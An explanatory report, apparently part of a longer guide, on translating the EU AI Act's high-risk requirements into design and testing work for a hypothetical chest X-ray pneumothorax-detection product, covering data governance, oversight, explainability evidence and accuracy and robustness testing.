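A high-risk system must comply with Articles 9 to 15, and its provider must have the quality management system described in Article 17. The table sorts these articles by the four kinds of rule and quotes the wording that gives the provider the most discretion.

| Article | Main duty | Open words | Kind of rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 9 | Manage risks and test the system | "as far as technically feasible" | Process duty |
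| 10 | Use suitable data and examine them for bias | "sufficiently representative" | Process duties and a principle |
| 11 | Write the technical documentation | Few, since Annex IV lists the contents | Process duty |
| 12 | Build in automatic logging | "appropriate to the intended purpose" | A thin performance requirement |
| 13 | Make the output interpretable and supply instructions | "sufficiently transparent" | A principle and a process duty |
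| 14 | Make human oversight possible | "as appropriate and proportionate" | A principle with some required functions |
| 15 | Be accurate, robust and secure | "appropriate level" | A principle and a process duty |
| 17 | Run a quality management system | "proportionate to the size" | Process duty |

The Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a system reaches the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. So nobody supervises the X-ray team under the Act while it collects images and trains its model. At the conformity assessment, the company has to show that the team did this properly, but by then better data would be expensive to get.

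Under Article 9, the company has to identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse. For example, a hospital short of radiologists might leave every unflagged X-ray until the next morning. The company then has to reduce the risks through design as far as technically feasible, until the remaining risk "is judged to be acceptable". The article doesn't specify who makes this judgment, but in practice the company decides first and the notified body can disagree.

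Article 9 also contains a testing instruction that a developer can follow directly. The company must test the system against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the intended purpose. The X-ray team therefore has to write down a target, say a sensitivity of 90%, before it tests, and an auditor can check that the target predates the test. This stops a team that measures 84% from deciding afterwards that 80% was enough. But a team that sets a target of 60% and reaches it has also followed the procedure. The notified body could object that 60% isn't appropriate for detecting collapsed lungs, but it would have to argue this on medical grounds because the Act gives no figure.

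### Article 10 and the data

Article 10 divides data into three sets. A team uses training data to fit the model, validation data to tune it and testing data to evaluate it independently before sale. Device engineers could misread "validation", because in their field it usually means showing that a finished product meets its users' needs. If a system isn't trained on data, the article's quality rules apply only to the testing data.

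The company needs data governance practices that cover, among other things, its design choices, where the data came from, and how staff label and clean them. It must also state its assumptions about what the data measure. This is useful for the X-ray team. If the team takes the label "no pneumothorax" from one radiologist's report, it is assuming that the radiologist missed nothing, which is least likely to be true of small collapses. The company must also assess whether it has enough suitable data and identify gaps that would prevent it from complying. The article does not specify how many images are enough or how many radiologists should label each one.

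It then requires all three sets to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible", complete and free of errors, in view of the intended purpose. Only relevance has no qualifier. X-rays of small children, for example, would be irrelevant to software intended for adults. It is harder to tell how free of errors the data must be. The most accurate labels would come from a CT scan of every patient, which is literally possible but would expose many people to radiation they don't medically need. The company will presumably read "possible" as "reasonable", but the notified body may disagree.

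"Sufficiently representative" is harder to apply. In the earlier example, bedside X-rays made up 8% of the company's training images but 30% of the images at the hospitals it wanted to sell to. If its test set of 1,000 images has the same 8% share, it contains 80 bedside images. If one in 20 of those shows a pneumothorax, there are only 4 cases. Missing one of them lowers the measured sensitivity for bedside images by 25 percentage points, so the estimate is very unreliable.

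Matching the hospitals' share would give the team 300 bedside images and 15 cases of pneumothorax, and one missed case would still lower the measured sensitivity by about 7 percentage points. The team would learn more from a separate set of 200 bedside X-rays that all show a pneumothorax, which would let it measure a sensitivity of 90% to within about 4 points, even though no hospital has only such patients. Article 10 seems to allow this, since it lets a provider meet the standards through a combination of data sets. But a company that copied the mix of patients at its customers' hospitals could argue equally well that its data were representative.

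The data must also take into account the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting in which people will use the system, as far as the intended purpose requires. Under Article 42, authorities presume that a company has met this requirement if it has trained and tested its system on data "reflecting" that setting. This helps a company whose images come from intensive care units like those of its customers, but is less useful in doubtful cases, because someone still has to decide whether images from three German hospitals reflect a hospital in Portugal.

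Finally, the company has to examine its data for biases that are likely to affect people's health or safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and take "appropriate measures" against any it finds. This covers more than unfair treatment of groups. For example, a model that has learned to recognise chest drains instead of pneumothoraces is biased in a way that endangers untreated patients of every background. But the Act does not define bias, name a measure of it or set a maximum difference between groups. Suppose the software finds 91 of 100 pneumothoraces in men and 87 of 100 in women. A difference that size could easily be due to chance. The company has to decide whether to collect more cases, retrain the model, mention the difference in the instructions or do nothing.

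To check for bias, the company may need sensitive data such as patients' ethnicity. The Act allows this exceptionally, when strictly necessary, and its conditions here are much more concrete. The company must be unable to detect and correct the bias with other data, including synthetic or anonymised data. It must use strong safeguards such as pseudonymisation, control and document who has access, and record why it needed the data. It must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended. Other parties may not receive or access the data, which seems to rule out sending them to an independent statistician. The 2026 amendment moved this permission from Article 10 to a new Article 4a, which already applies, so that companies can prepare before their other duties begin. The permission covers only detecting and correcting bias, so the company needs a separate legal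 basis under data protection law to train on X-rays, which are themselves health data.

### Documentation, logs, oversight and quality management

Article 11 requires the company to prepare technical documentation before it sells the system, showing that the system complies with the other requirements. Small and mid-sized companies may use a simplified form, which the Commission still has to design.

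Article 12 requires the software itself to be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime, and an auditor can check whether it does. The company chooses which events to record, as long as they help to identify risks, monitor the product after sale and monitor its operation. The software might log the score for every image, or only the images it flags. If it logs only flags, nobody can later find out how close it came to flagging an image that it missed.

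Article 13 requires that deployers be able to interpret the system's output and use it appropriately. It lists what the instructions must contain, but several items are conditional. The company must always state the level of accuracy, but it must report performance for particular patient groups only "when appropriate" and describe features that help explain the output only "where applicable". If the X-ray software shows only a flag, the company could argue that it has no such features to describe.

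Article 14 requires the company to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. These people must be able to understand its limits, notice when they are relying on it too much, disregard its output and stop it safely. Stopping the X-ray software could simply mean that the reading list goes back to the order in which images arrived. The company has to decide how much of this to build into the product and how much to leave to the hospital. A warning in the manual about over-reliance and a screen that measurably reduces it could both count as compliance, though they would cost very different amounts.

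Article 15 covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Its list of attacks on AI is fairly technical and includes tampering with the training data and inputs designed to make the model fail. The company needs measures against these "where appropriate". For some other products, an AI system that meets the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's general cybersecurity law for digital products, counts as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15. That law excludes medical devices, so the X-ray company can't meet the requirement this way.

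Article 17 lists 13 things that a quality management system must cover, including procedures for designing and testing the AI system, managing its data and reporting serious incidents, and a framework for who is responsible for what. The company must document which tests it will run before, during and after development, and how often, but it chooses both. A smaller company may have a simpler quality management system if this doesn't reduce the level of protection. The European Parliament's research service reports that the first harmonised standard for high-risk AI, which concerns quality management, was published in October 2026.

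### How the duties fit into device law

Most of this will be familiar to a device manufacturer, and the Act lets the company combine much of it with its MDR obligations. The company can handle the AI risks within its existing risk management and add the 13 items to its existing quality system. It must produce a single set of technical documentation and one declaration of conformity for both laws. The notified body checks both laws in one procedure, so the X-ray company won't need a second audit by a separate AI inspector.

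The Act does change what the notified body can do in that assessment, because parts of Annex VII also apply to medical devices. Where relevant, the notified body gets full access to the training, validation and testing data. It can demand further tests, and it can run its own if the company's tests don't satisfy it. If the training data fail to meet the requirements, the company has to retrain the model before it applies again. The open wording of Article 10 is therefore a serious commercial risk, because a disagreement about whether the data are "sufficiently representative" could delay the device by months.

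The MDR's sampling rules still apply, according to the Medical Device Coordination Group, so a notified body may not review every device's documentation before it issues a certificate. For class IIa devices, it has to examine the documentation of at least one representative device in each category, and for class IIb, at least one in each generic device group. A company with a single product can expect a full review, but a large manufacturer with a dozen similar imaging products may get its certificate before anyone outside the company has read the data documentation for most of them.

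*MDCG 2025-6* has 36 questions, and many of the answers restate the two laws side by side, but a few add something a developer can use. It lists characteristics of the intended patients that the data sets should represent adequately, such as age, sex, ethnicity, location and medical condition. It also lists the environment of use and the measurement inputs, which for the X-ray team would mean the wards and the X-ray machines. Article 10 has no such list, and a team could turn this one into the columns of a table and count its images. The group asks for a sample of "adequate size" but doesn't say how large that is.

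The group also points out that a highly autonomous surgical robot should not allow someone to intervene at a critical moment of an operation if that would put the patient at risk. Article 14 should therefore not be read as requiring that people can always interrupt an AI system. The general text lacks this medical knowledge, although "safe state" in Article 14 leaves room for it.

The group leaves the hardest questions to later documents. It expects to work out how Article 10 applies to medical devices only after the Commission issues general guidelines on the high-risk requirements. Its answers are not legally binding and don't represent the Commission's official position.

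### Provisions that are specific

The Act does prescribe some steps. Annex IV lists in some detail the minimum contents of the technical documentation. The company must describe how it obtained, selected, labelled and cleaned its data, and which computing resources it used. It must state its main design choices and the reasons for them, and explain why its performance metrics suit the system. It must also include its test reports, dated and signed by the people responsible.

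Annex IV covers most of the choices the X-ray team has to make before sale. The team would have to record which hospitals supplied the images, who decided what each image showed, and why it chose to measure sensitivity. Having to describe a labelling procedure also makes a team more likely to have one. But Annex IV only specifies what to report and leaves the choices themselves open. The team could use one radiologist per image or a panel of three and report either under the same heading. If the notified body thinks one radiologist is too few, it has to rely on the open-ended wording of Article 10 or 15.

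The Act is more specific about how long records must be kept. The provider must keep the technical documentation available to the authorities for ten years after it places the system on the market. It must keep the automatic logs under its control for a period that suits the intended purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. These periods are easy to check, but they may not much help an investigator who wants to know, two years after launch, why the software missed a collapsed lung. The documentation would still exist, but if the company had kept its logs only for the minimum period, the record of that X-ray could be gone.

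Articles 12 and 14 each contain one paragraph that reads like an engineering specification, but both paragraphs apply only to the remote biometric identification systems in point 1(a) of Annex III, such as cameras that pick out faces in a crowd (Osborne Clarke's edition). Article 12(3) requires the logs to record at least the start and end time of each use, the reference database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. Under Article 14(5), nobody may act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. So the X-ray company does not have to log the start and end of each use, and no second radiologist has to confirm a flag.

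These two paragraphs suggest that the legislators were willing to write precise rules when they had one use in mind. They knew what a face recognition system searches and what a false match can do to someone, so they could specify the log and the check. An equivalent paragraph for imaging software might require a log of the score and the model version for each image, but that requirement would make no sense in a general article that also covers lifts.

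For the X-ray software, then, the Act requires some steps that a developer can carry out and an outsider can check. The team must build a logging function, set thresholds before testing, state the model's accuracy in the instructions and keep records for the required periods. Bakumenko and colleagues overstate their case if they call the whole Act principle-based. But none of these steps sets a minimum for how well the model must work or specifies a test it must pass.

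### When the duties begin

The AI Act's duties for medical devices start on 2 August 2028. *MDCG 2025-6* still gives 2 August 2027, because it came out before the amendment. The duties may also be reduced before they start, because the Commission has until 2 August 2027 to use its mandate to limit those in Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 that device law already covers.

The exemption for devices already on the market now covers a whole type and model. The Medical Device Coordination Group had read the original rule as exempting only individual products already placed on the market, so new copies of an old model would have had to comply. Under the broader exemption, an X-ray product launched in 2027 could stay on sale for years without meeting Article 10, provided that the company does not change its design.

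That may be difficult with AI, since companies like to retrain their models as new images come in. The Act doesn't specify how much retraining counts as a significant change in design. It is clearer about a related term, "substantial modification". If a system keeps learning after sale, changes that the company planned and documented at the first assessment don't count as substantial modifications. A company whose product was never assessed under the Act has no such plan to rely on.

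Providers and deployers of older systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design has not changed. The Act does not define "public authority". If public hospitals count, which seems possible in countries where the state runs them, much of the older medical AI in Europe would have to meet the new requirements by that date.

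## Turning the transparency requirement into design work

For the chest X-ray software, "transparency" can mean telling people that AI is in use, documenting the product, helping a radiologist interpret a particular flag, or showing how the model reaches its scores. A technical writer could produce much of the documentation, but showing how the model works is a research problem.

### What the AI Act requires under each meaning

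Since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission, Article 50 of the Act has required providers to design AI systems so that people know when they are interacting directly with one. This hardly affects the X-ray software, because the patient never interacts with it and the radiologist already knows where the flags come from.

The European Commission's edition of *Article 13* is most specific about documentation. The instructions must cover the system's purpose, accuracy, expected lifetime and maintenance, as well as any foreseeable circumstances that could affect its accuracy. For example, a company that knows its software misses more cases on bedside X-rays has to tell the hospital.

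The article also requires that the hospital be able to interpret the output, but the company chooses how. It could mark a region of the image. If it uses the lower threshold from the earlier example, it could also explain in the instructions that only about one flag in six is right. Adding that sentence takes very little work and may help a radiologist more than a marked image would.

| Meaning of transparency | Example for the X-ray software | What the AI Act requires |
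| --- | --- | --- |
| Telling people that AI is in use | A notice on the screen | Article 50 requires it for direct interaction |
| Documenting the product | Instructions with accuracy figures and known limits | Article 13 requires it and lists the contents |
| Making a single output interpretable | A marked region, or guidance on what a score means | Article 13 requires the result and leaves the means open |
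| Exposing how the model works | A model that shows its intermediate findings | Article 13 requires a description of such features only "where applicable" |

Article 13 doesn't require AI systems to explain their reasoning to users, but some medical researchers read the Act as requiring it. *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* (2025) states that any AI system in clinical practice will have to do so. *Transparency and Provision of Information*, from the aai-institute, lists explanation techniques only as one way for engineers to help meet several parts of Article 13. *Medicine, healthcare and the AI act* (Vardas, Marketou and Vardas, 2025) points out that the Act has no concrete standard for acceptable transparency, in medicine or elsewhere.

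### What companies disclose now

Documentation is the easiest of the four to audit. In 2024, Fehr and colleagues audited it for the 14 certified radiology products described earlier, and the main gaps included training data and limits on use. In the United States, *Evaluating transparency in AI/ML model characteristics for FDA-reviewed medical devices* (2025) scored the public summaries of FDA-reviewed devices against a list of characteristics, and the typical summary omitted most of them.

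Article 13 should improve the information hospitals receive, but it might not improve these scores much. The company has to give the instructions to the deployer, but the article doesn't require it to publish them. Much of what the auditors looked for, such as details of the training data, is also required only "when appropriate".

### Four ways to explain a flag

Researchers call the coloured map described earlier a heat map, or saliency map. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical images. The most common method was Grad-CAM, which 20 of the studies used.

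In a typical image classifier, the last stage before the score divides the image into a coarse grid and computes a set of features for each cell. Grad-CAM weights each feature by its effect on the score, adds up the weighted features in each cell and keeps the positive totals. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, set out an exact relation for networks that average the cells to get the score. Let M(u,v) be the total in the cell at row u and column v before Grad-CAM discards the negative ones, N the number of cells, z the score before its conversion to a probability, and b a constant. Then

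Σ M(u,v) = N × (z − b)

The full map is therefore the score itself, spread over the image. It shows where the evidence lies but doesn't independently check the score. A confident false alarm also produces a strong map, because it rests on a lot of apparent evidence.

The grid also limits the detail. Chapagai and colleagues trained a convolutional network (a standard type of image classifier) that used a 10 by 10 grid, so each cell is about 4 centimetres across on a full-size chest X-ray. The rim of air in a small pneumothorax can be narrower than that.

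Heat maps belong to a broader family of methods called feature attribution. Two popular methods, LIME and SHAP, work with almost any model. LIME hides random combinations of image patches, records how the score changes and fits a simple formula that gives each patch a weight. SHAP divides the difference between this score and a typical score among the inputs, using a rule from game theory for sharing a prize among players. For a table of patient data, the result is a ranked list in which age might come first. For an X-ray, it is usually another coloured map, which may not match the Grad-CAM one. When Chapagai and colleagues measured how strongly each map concentrated on the chest, LIME agreed only weakly with the other two methods for their convolutional network.

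Inherently interpretable models have the explanation built in. A prototype model compares parts of the image with typical examples it has learned. A "concept bottleneck" model first detects features that a doctor would recognise and then calculates its answer from those alone. For a pneumothorax, these could be a visible edge of the lung and an absence of lung markings beyond it. If a radiologist can see that the software mistook a skin fold for the edge of the lung, they have a clear reason to overrule it. However, the company would have to pay experts to label every concept in the training images, and the step from pixels to "lung edge" would remain as opaque as before.

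The software can also show how uncertain a flag is, for example by displaying how far the score lies above the threshold, or whether the score changes when the software reads a mirror image of the same X-ray. This information helps the radiologist decide how much to trust the flag, but it doesn't explain why the software raised it.

### Testing faithfulness and stability

*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast MRI, defines a faithful explanation as one that identifies all the image regions that substantially influence the output, and no others. A reader can't verify this by looking at the explanation map. For example, a map centred on a collapsed lung looks convincing even if the model responded to a chest drain beside it.

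In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues replaced a model's learned weights with random numbers and found that some kinds of heat map barely changed, so those maps can't have depended much on what the model had learned. Both models in the study by Chapagai and colleagues passed this test, since their maps became almost unrelated to the originals, but a pass rules out only the worst case, in which the maps barely depend on what the model learned.

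Another approach is to hide the regions that the map marks as important and check whether the score falls. *Demystifying Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 review of 124 studies of medical imaging, recommends doing this in 5 to 10 steps for X-rays and CT scans. An engineer can follow that instruction, but the result depends on what replaces the hidden region. A grey square in the middle of a lung is unlike anything in the training data, and the score may fall for that reason alone. Hooker and colleagues dealt with this by retraining the model on the altered images, and found that several methods ranked pixels hardly better than chance. However, retraining the model for every test takes a lot of computation.

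To test stability, the team can make small changes to an X-ray that leave the score the same and check whether the map changes. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* cites earlier work in which changes too small for a person to see altered the maps. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026), a position paper, argues that stability depends on the model and the explanation method together. If that is right, the X-ray company has to repeat its stability tests whenever it retrains the model, even if it keeps the same explanation method.

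### Whether heat maps mark the right place

In an unusually large test on chest X-rays, Chapagai and colleagues trained two models, a convolutional network and a vision transformer (a newer design), on images from one American hospital. They then evaluated about 300,000 decisions per model at that hospital, Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi.

For 520 findings from Stanford, the brightest point of the Grad-CAM map fell inside the area that radiologists had outlined 57.5% of the time with the convolutional network and 38.1% with the transformer. Other radiologists, asked to mark the most representative point, hit the area 88.8% of the time. Large findings were much easier to hit than small ones. At the training hospital, the convolutional network's map hit 96.4% of enlarged hearts, while the transformer's map never hit a pneumothorax.

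They also asked whether a flag is more likely to be right when its map is plausible, which matters more to a radiologist. They defined plausibility as the share of the map's weight that fell on the chest, divided by the share of the image that the chest occupied. A value of 1 means that the map is no more concentrated on the chest than if its weight were spread evenly across the image.

In Hanoi, 56.6% of the convolutional network's flags were false alarms. Keeping only the half of the flags in which the network was most confident reduced this to 42.1%, while keeping the half with the most plausible maps reduced it to 50.3%. At the training hospital, selecting flags by their maps was slightly worse than keeping them all. Adding map plausibility to a confidence-based error detector did not meaningfully improve it at any site.

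This is strong evidence against using such heat maps as an automatic alarm. It is weaker evidence against having radiologists check them, because the measure of plausibility is crude. A map that highlighted a chest drain or the wrong lung would count as perfectly plausible, though a radiologist might notice either error. Chapagai and colleagues didn't test this with radiologists. The Stanford images also included only 16 pneumothoraces, and the Hanoi images only 18.

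Newer products may use vision-language models, which answer written questions about an image. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Attention Without Grounding*, tested heat maps from several of these models on chest X-rays. To measure how much each part of an image mattered, they divided it into a grid of up to 256 patches, greyed out one patch at a time and recorded how much the model's answer weakened. They then compared the results with the heat map. For three versions of Google's MedGemma, the correlation was slightly negative, between −0.05 and −0.17, so the maps tended to highlight patches that mattered less. Another model, LLaVA-RAD, had a positive correlation of 0.14, but it gave the same answer 99.1% of the time without the image.

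Two ordinary X-ray classifiers did better in the same study, with maps that matched the radiologists' outlines significantly more often than scrambled maps did. But beating scrambled maps is a low bar, and the brightest point of one classifier's map fell inside the outline in only 37.5% of cases.

The greying-out test would suit the X-ray company. Testing 500 images with 256 patches each would require 128,000 runs of the model, which is feasible for a model of this size. The company would still have to decide how high the correlation must be before it shows the map to anyone.

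### Whether explanations improve clinicians' decisions

An imperfect map could still help. Ud Din and colleagues found 34 studies that directly measured the effect on clinical decisions, and 23 of them reported an improvement. *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine*, a scoping review, is less encouraging. Of 13 studies, five found better performance with explanations, six found no effect and two found worse performance.

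Part of the difference may arise because Ud Din and colleagues also counted studies that compared explained AI with no AI at all, where the AI's answer could account for the whole gain. One of the better studies in their review, in which 35 neurosurgeons graded brain tumours on 25 MRI scans, separates the effect of the answer from that of the explanation. The neurosurgeons' accuracy was 82.5% on their own, 87.7% when they saw the AI's answer and 88.5% when they also saw a heat map. The last increase could easily be due to chance. In another of the better studies, with 28 clinicians assessing breast cancer, more detailed explanations lowered accuracy compared with the simplest version of the AI.

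The reviewers are more hopeful about explanations that use examples or medical concepts. In one experiment with 16 clinicians, seeing similar past cases raised accuracy from 78.8% to 80.9%. But the largest study they cite for example-based explanations had 118 participants who weren't medical experts, and it mainly measured understanding, trust and satisfaction. The median study in the review had ten clinicians, and the reviewers rated 31 studies at high risk of bias.

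The effect also depends on who is reading the X-ray. Morton's *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts* describes an experiment by Susanne Gaube and colleagues in which doctors in internal and emergency medicine read chest X-rays significantly better with annotated AI advice. Radiologists improved only slightly, and not significantly. The company's intended users are radiologists, so it should expect less from annotations than a company selling to emergency departments.

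*Fool Me Once?* (2024), which compared written and visual explanations, found that even an accurate explanation misled people into agreeing with the AI when the AI's answer was wrong. Explanations helped when the explanation and the answer were both right or both wrong.

The most favourable recent result is for written reasoning. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to four groups and gave each radiologist 20 cases with CT or MRI images. One group worked alone. The other three received output from GPT-4, now an old model, in the form of a bare diagnosis, a list of possible diagnoses or step-by-step reasoning. The radiologists given step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those working alone and 7.2 points more accurate than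 those given a bare diagnosis.

However, GPT-4 was right in 16 of the 20 cases when it reasoned step by step and in 15 when it gave only a diagnosis, so some of the 7.2 points may come from better advice. Step-by-step reasoning still did better after the researchers adjusted for this statistically. When they looked only at cases where all versions of the AI were equally right or wrong, they found no significant benefit from it, though this also removed the cases in which the format could matter most. It's plausible that written reasons help radiologists, but the experiment wasn't designed to test whether those reasons reflect how the model reached its answer.

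### The dispute over explainability

*How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians* notes that many clinicians say they want to understand how models make predictions. Like the emergency dispatchers in Copenhagen, a radiologist who disagrees with a flag has little basis for deciding whether to trust it if the software gives no reason. On this view, good average results aren't enough, because a radiologist can't tell from a sensitivity of 90% whether the software is right about a particular patient.

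Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argued in *The false hope of current approaches to explainability in artificial intelligence in health care* (2021) that current methods can't fill this gap. They accepted that explanations can help developers find faults in a model as a whole. But they thought that for a single patient, a heat map shows only which area of the image influenced the model's output, and the clinician has to guess which feature in that area mattered. If the bright area covers a collapsed lung, the radiologist will assume that the model detected the collapse. Ghassemi and her colleagues recommended thorough validation, including at other hospitals, and warned against requiring explainability for clinical use.

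Cynthia Rudin had already expressed similar doubts in 2019, but she argued that developers should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining opaque ones after the fact. Amann and colleagues took a middle position in *To explain or not to explain?* (2022). After re-examining the Copenhagen tool, they concluded that the value of an explanation depends on factors such as the users, the setting and the system's role in the decision.

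The newer experiments mostly support Ghassemi and colleagues on heat maps. Confidence scores identified false alarms better than the maps did, and the neurosurgeons gained almost nothing from seeing a map. If the software shows a map only when it flags an image, the map can't help with patients the software misses. There are too few good studies of concept-based models to extend their conclusion to every kind of explanation. A radiologist also can't learn from validation at other hospitals which individual flags are wrong. A displayed confidence level looks like the best of the tested options for identifying those, though it is imperfect.

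Article 13 doesn't settle the disagreement. Suppose one company shows a heat map with every flag and describes it in the instructions as helping to explain the output. A competitor shows only a flag and a probability, but reports its tool's accuracy at five outside hospitals and tells radiologists how often flags at each probability level are right. Both companies can claim that hospitals are able to interpret the output and use it appropriately.

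A notified body would have some basis for questioning the first company, because the instructions must be "correct and clear". Instructions that present the heat map as the reason for the flag are arguably incorrect if the map fails a faithfulness test, but the Act doesn't require anyone to run one. Vardas and colleagues speculate that accuracy may gradually take precedence over access to the algorithm's workings, which would favour the second company.

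### MQG4AI: a development record with a score

*MQG4AI* (Elia, Lopez and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to turn general demands such as transparency into entries in a development record. It divides a project into "quality gates", each covering a design decision or a stage of development. For every decision, the team records what information it needs, which method it uses, who should see the result, what remains uncertain and which risk the decision addresses.

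In the worked example on explanations, the X-ray company would first record the purpose of its coloured map, whether the map explains single images or the whole model, and whether the company generates it after training. The company would then have to address the risks that radiologists don't understand the map and that the map doesn't accurately reflect how the model works.

For the risk of unfaithfulness, Elia and colleagues include a score for LIME and SHAP explanations:

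score = fidelity × robustness

Fidelity is 1 if the explanations pass two randomisation tests, one with random model weights and one with a model trained on shuffled labels, and 0 otherwise. Robustness ranges from 0 to 1 and measures how similar the ranking of important features remains when the team trains and tests on slightly different portions of the data. The overall score equals the robustness if the explanations pass both randomisation tests, and 0 if they don't. As a rule of thumb, a score above 0.8 is good. Below that, the team should generate new explanations and consider changing the model, the data or the explanation method.

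This is much closer to an engineering step than Article 13 is, because it has a method, a number and a consequence, and an outsider could repeat the calculation. But the 0.8 isn't based on any effect on doctors or patients, and Elia and colleagues had not yet tried their record in a real medical project. The score also works better for tables of patient data than for X-rays. A team can compare the rank of "age" across data sets because it means the same thing for every patient, but a given pixel may show lung in one image and shoulder in the next.

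A high score would also not show that the model is safe. A model that detects chest drains instead of collapsed lungs could have faithful and stable explanations that all highlight the drain. It would score close to 1, and the company would discover the problem only if someone who can read X-rays looked at the maps.

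## Turning accuracy and robustness requirements into tests

Article 15(1) of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. "Appropriate" is too vague to test against, so the X-ray team first has to decide which errors matter, which conditions the software must handle, and how much worse it may perform in them.

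### Robustness of what, and to what

*Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) splits these decisions into "robustness of what" and "robustness to what". The team first names the aspect of performance that has to stay stable, such as sensitivity at the chosen threshold, and then the changes the software has to withstand, such as a different X-ray machine or a patient lying at an angle. The team also needs a baseline measured under normal conditions and a limit on how far performance may fall below it. Tamponi and colleagues think the limit should be tighter where the risks are higher, as in clinical decisions, but don't propose a figure.

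In their account, the relevant changes depend on the use case, the data and the model. If the company sells to intensive care units, the use case includes bedside machines, tubes and patients who can't hold their breath. The type of data matters because images can be noisy or blurred, while tables of patient data can have missing entries. The model matters because different designs are vulnerable to different changes. For instance, a common training technique called batch normalisation improves accuracy but makes some models more likely to make errors on deliberately altered images.

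Tamponi and colleagues compare two published studies of similar image classifiers. One team, working on kidney cancer in tissue slides, attacked its model with six kinds of deliberately altered image, each at three strengths. The other trained a model to find signs of tuberculosis on chest X-rays from Shenzhen and tested it on American ones. Tamponi and colleagues conclude that small differences in context lead to very different tests. That seems right, but the tests also differ because the two groups chose to study different problems. A company selling the kidney tool would have to test it on slides from other hospitals too, because laboratories stain tissue differently. The three drivers help a team list possible threats but give it little reason to rule any out.

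In the European Commission's edition of the Act, the duty to be resilient to errors is in paragraph 4 of Article 15, not paragraph 3 as Tamponi and colleagues state. Paragraph 4 also covers feedback loops, in which a system that keeps learning after sale learns from its own outputs. This could happen to the X-ray software if the company retrained it on reports by radiologists who had already seen its flags.

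Researchers don't agree on what robustness means either. *A scoping review of robustness concepts for machine learning in healthcare* (Balendran, Beji and colleagues, 2025) found eight meanings in 274 studies. A model could be robust to altered inputs, missing data, wrong labels, rare outcomes, the choice of input features, the choice of model and settings, data from elsewhere, or deliberate attacks. Altered inputs were the most common, at 27% of the cases counted, and rare outcomes the least common, at 3%. Two companies could therefore both call their products robust after running entirely different tests.

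### How many X-rays the team needs

Even the baseline takes a lot of data. All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the company wants to show that its software has a sensitivity of 93%, with a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus 3 percentage points. The usual approximation for the number of X-rays it needs is

n = 1.96² × 0.93 × (1 − 0.93) / 0.03² ≈ 278

The factor 1.96 comes from the 95% confidence level. All 278 images must show a pneumothorax, because sensitivity is calculated only from images that do. If 2% of X-rays show one, the team has to go through about 13,900 consecutive images to find enough. It could save work by searching hospital records for known cases, but it would mostly find cases that somebody had already noticed, and the software is supposed to help with the ones that people overlook.

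Radiologists will also want to know how many flags are correct:

share of correct flags = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

If the software has a specificity of 90%, about 16% of its flags are correct when 2% of X-rays show a pneumothorax. In a unit where 10% of X-rays show one, about 51% of the same software's flags are correct.

| Number in the example | Could a general law fix it? |
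| --- | --- |
| Confidence level of 95% | Yes. It is a convention and means the same in every field. |
| Margin of 3 points | Partly. A law could set a maximum, but makers of software for rare diseases might never find enough cases. |
| Sensitivity of 93% | No. It depends on what happens to patients whose images the software doesn't flag. |
| Specificity of 90% | No. It depends on how much time radiologists can spend on false alarms. |
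| Prevalence of 2% or 10% | No. It is a fact about the hospital, though a law could make the company state which figure it assumed. |
| 278 cases and 13,900 images | Only indirectly, since they follow from the other numbers. |

Article 15(3) requires the company to declare its system's accuracy, but not the confidence interval. A competitor that tested only 30 cases and found 28 of them could also declare a sensitivity of 93%, even though the true figure could plausibly be between 79% and 98%. Requiring companies to report the interval would make sense for lifts and CV-sorting software as well as for X-rays, so the Act's breadth doesn't explain why Article 15 omits this requirement.

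### Testing at other hospitals and in later years

The easiest way to test a model is to set aside a random part of the images before training. But those images come from the same machines, wards and years as the training images, so the test shows little about how the software will do elsewhere. The team can make the test harder by training on images up to 2023 and testing on later ones, or by keeping all of one hospital's images for testing. In an external validation, somebody runs the finished software on patients from a hospital that was not involved in its development.

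A model's performance can drop sharply on images from a different source. In *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, Rafferty and Rajan (2025) trained seven network designs on each of four public collections of chest X-rays, from Boston, Stanford, Maryland and Spain, and tested every model on all four. One of their measures was AUROC, the probability that a model gives a random patient with the disease a higher score than a random patient without it. A perfect model has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. One design, trained on the Boston images, scored 0.88 on new images from Boston and 0.50 on images from Stanford. The same design trained on the Spanish images scored 0.94 on images from Spain, 0.81 on those from Maryland and 0.65 on those from Stanford.

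The thresholds also transferred poorly. Rafferty and Rajan set them on each model's home data and kept them unchanged on other data, as a hospital that bought the software might have to. Most models then found nearly all the disease but also flagged a great many healthy patients.

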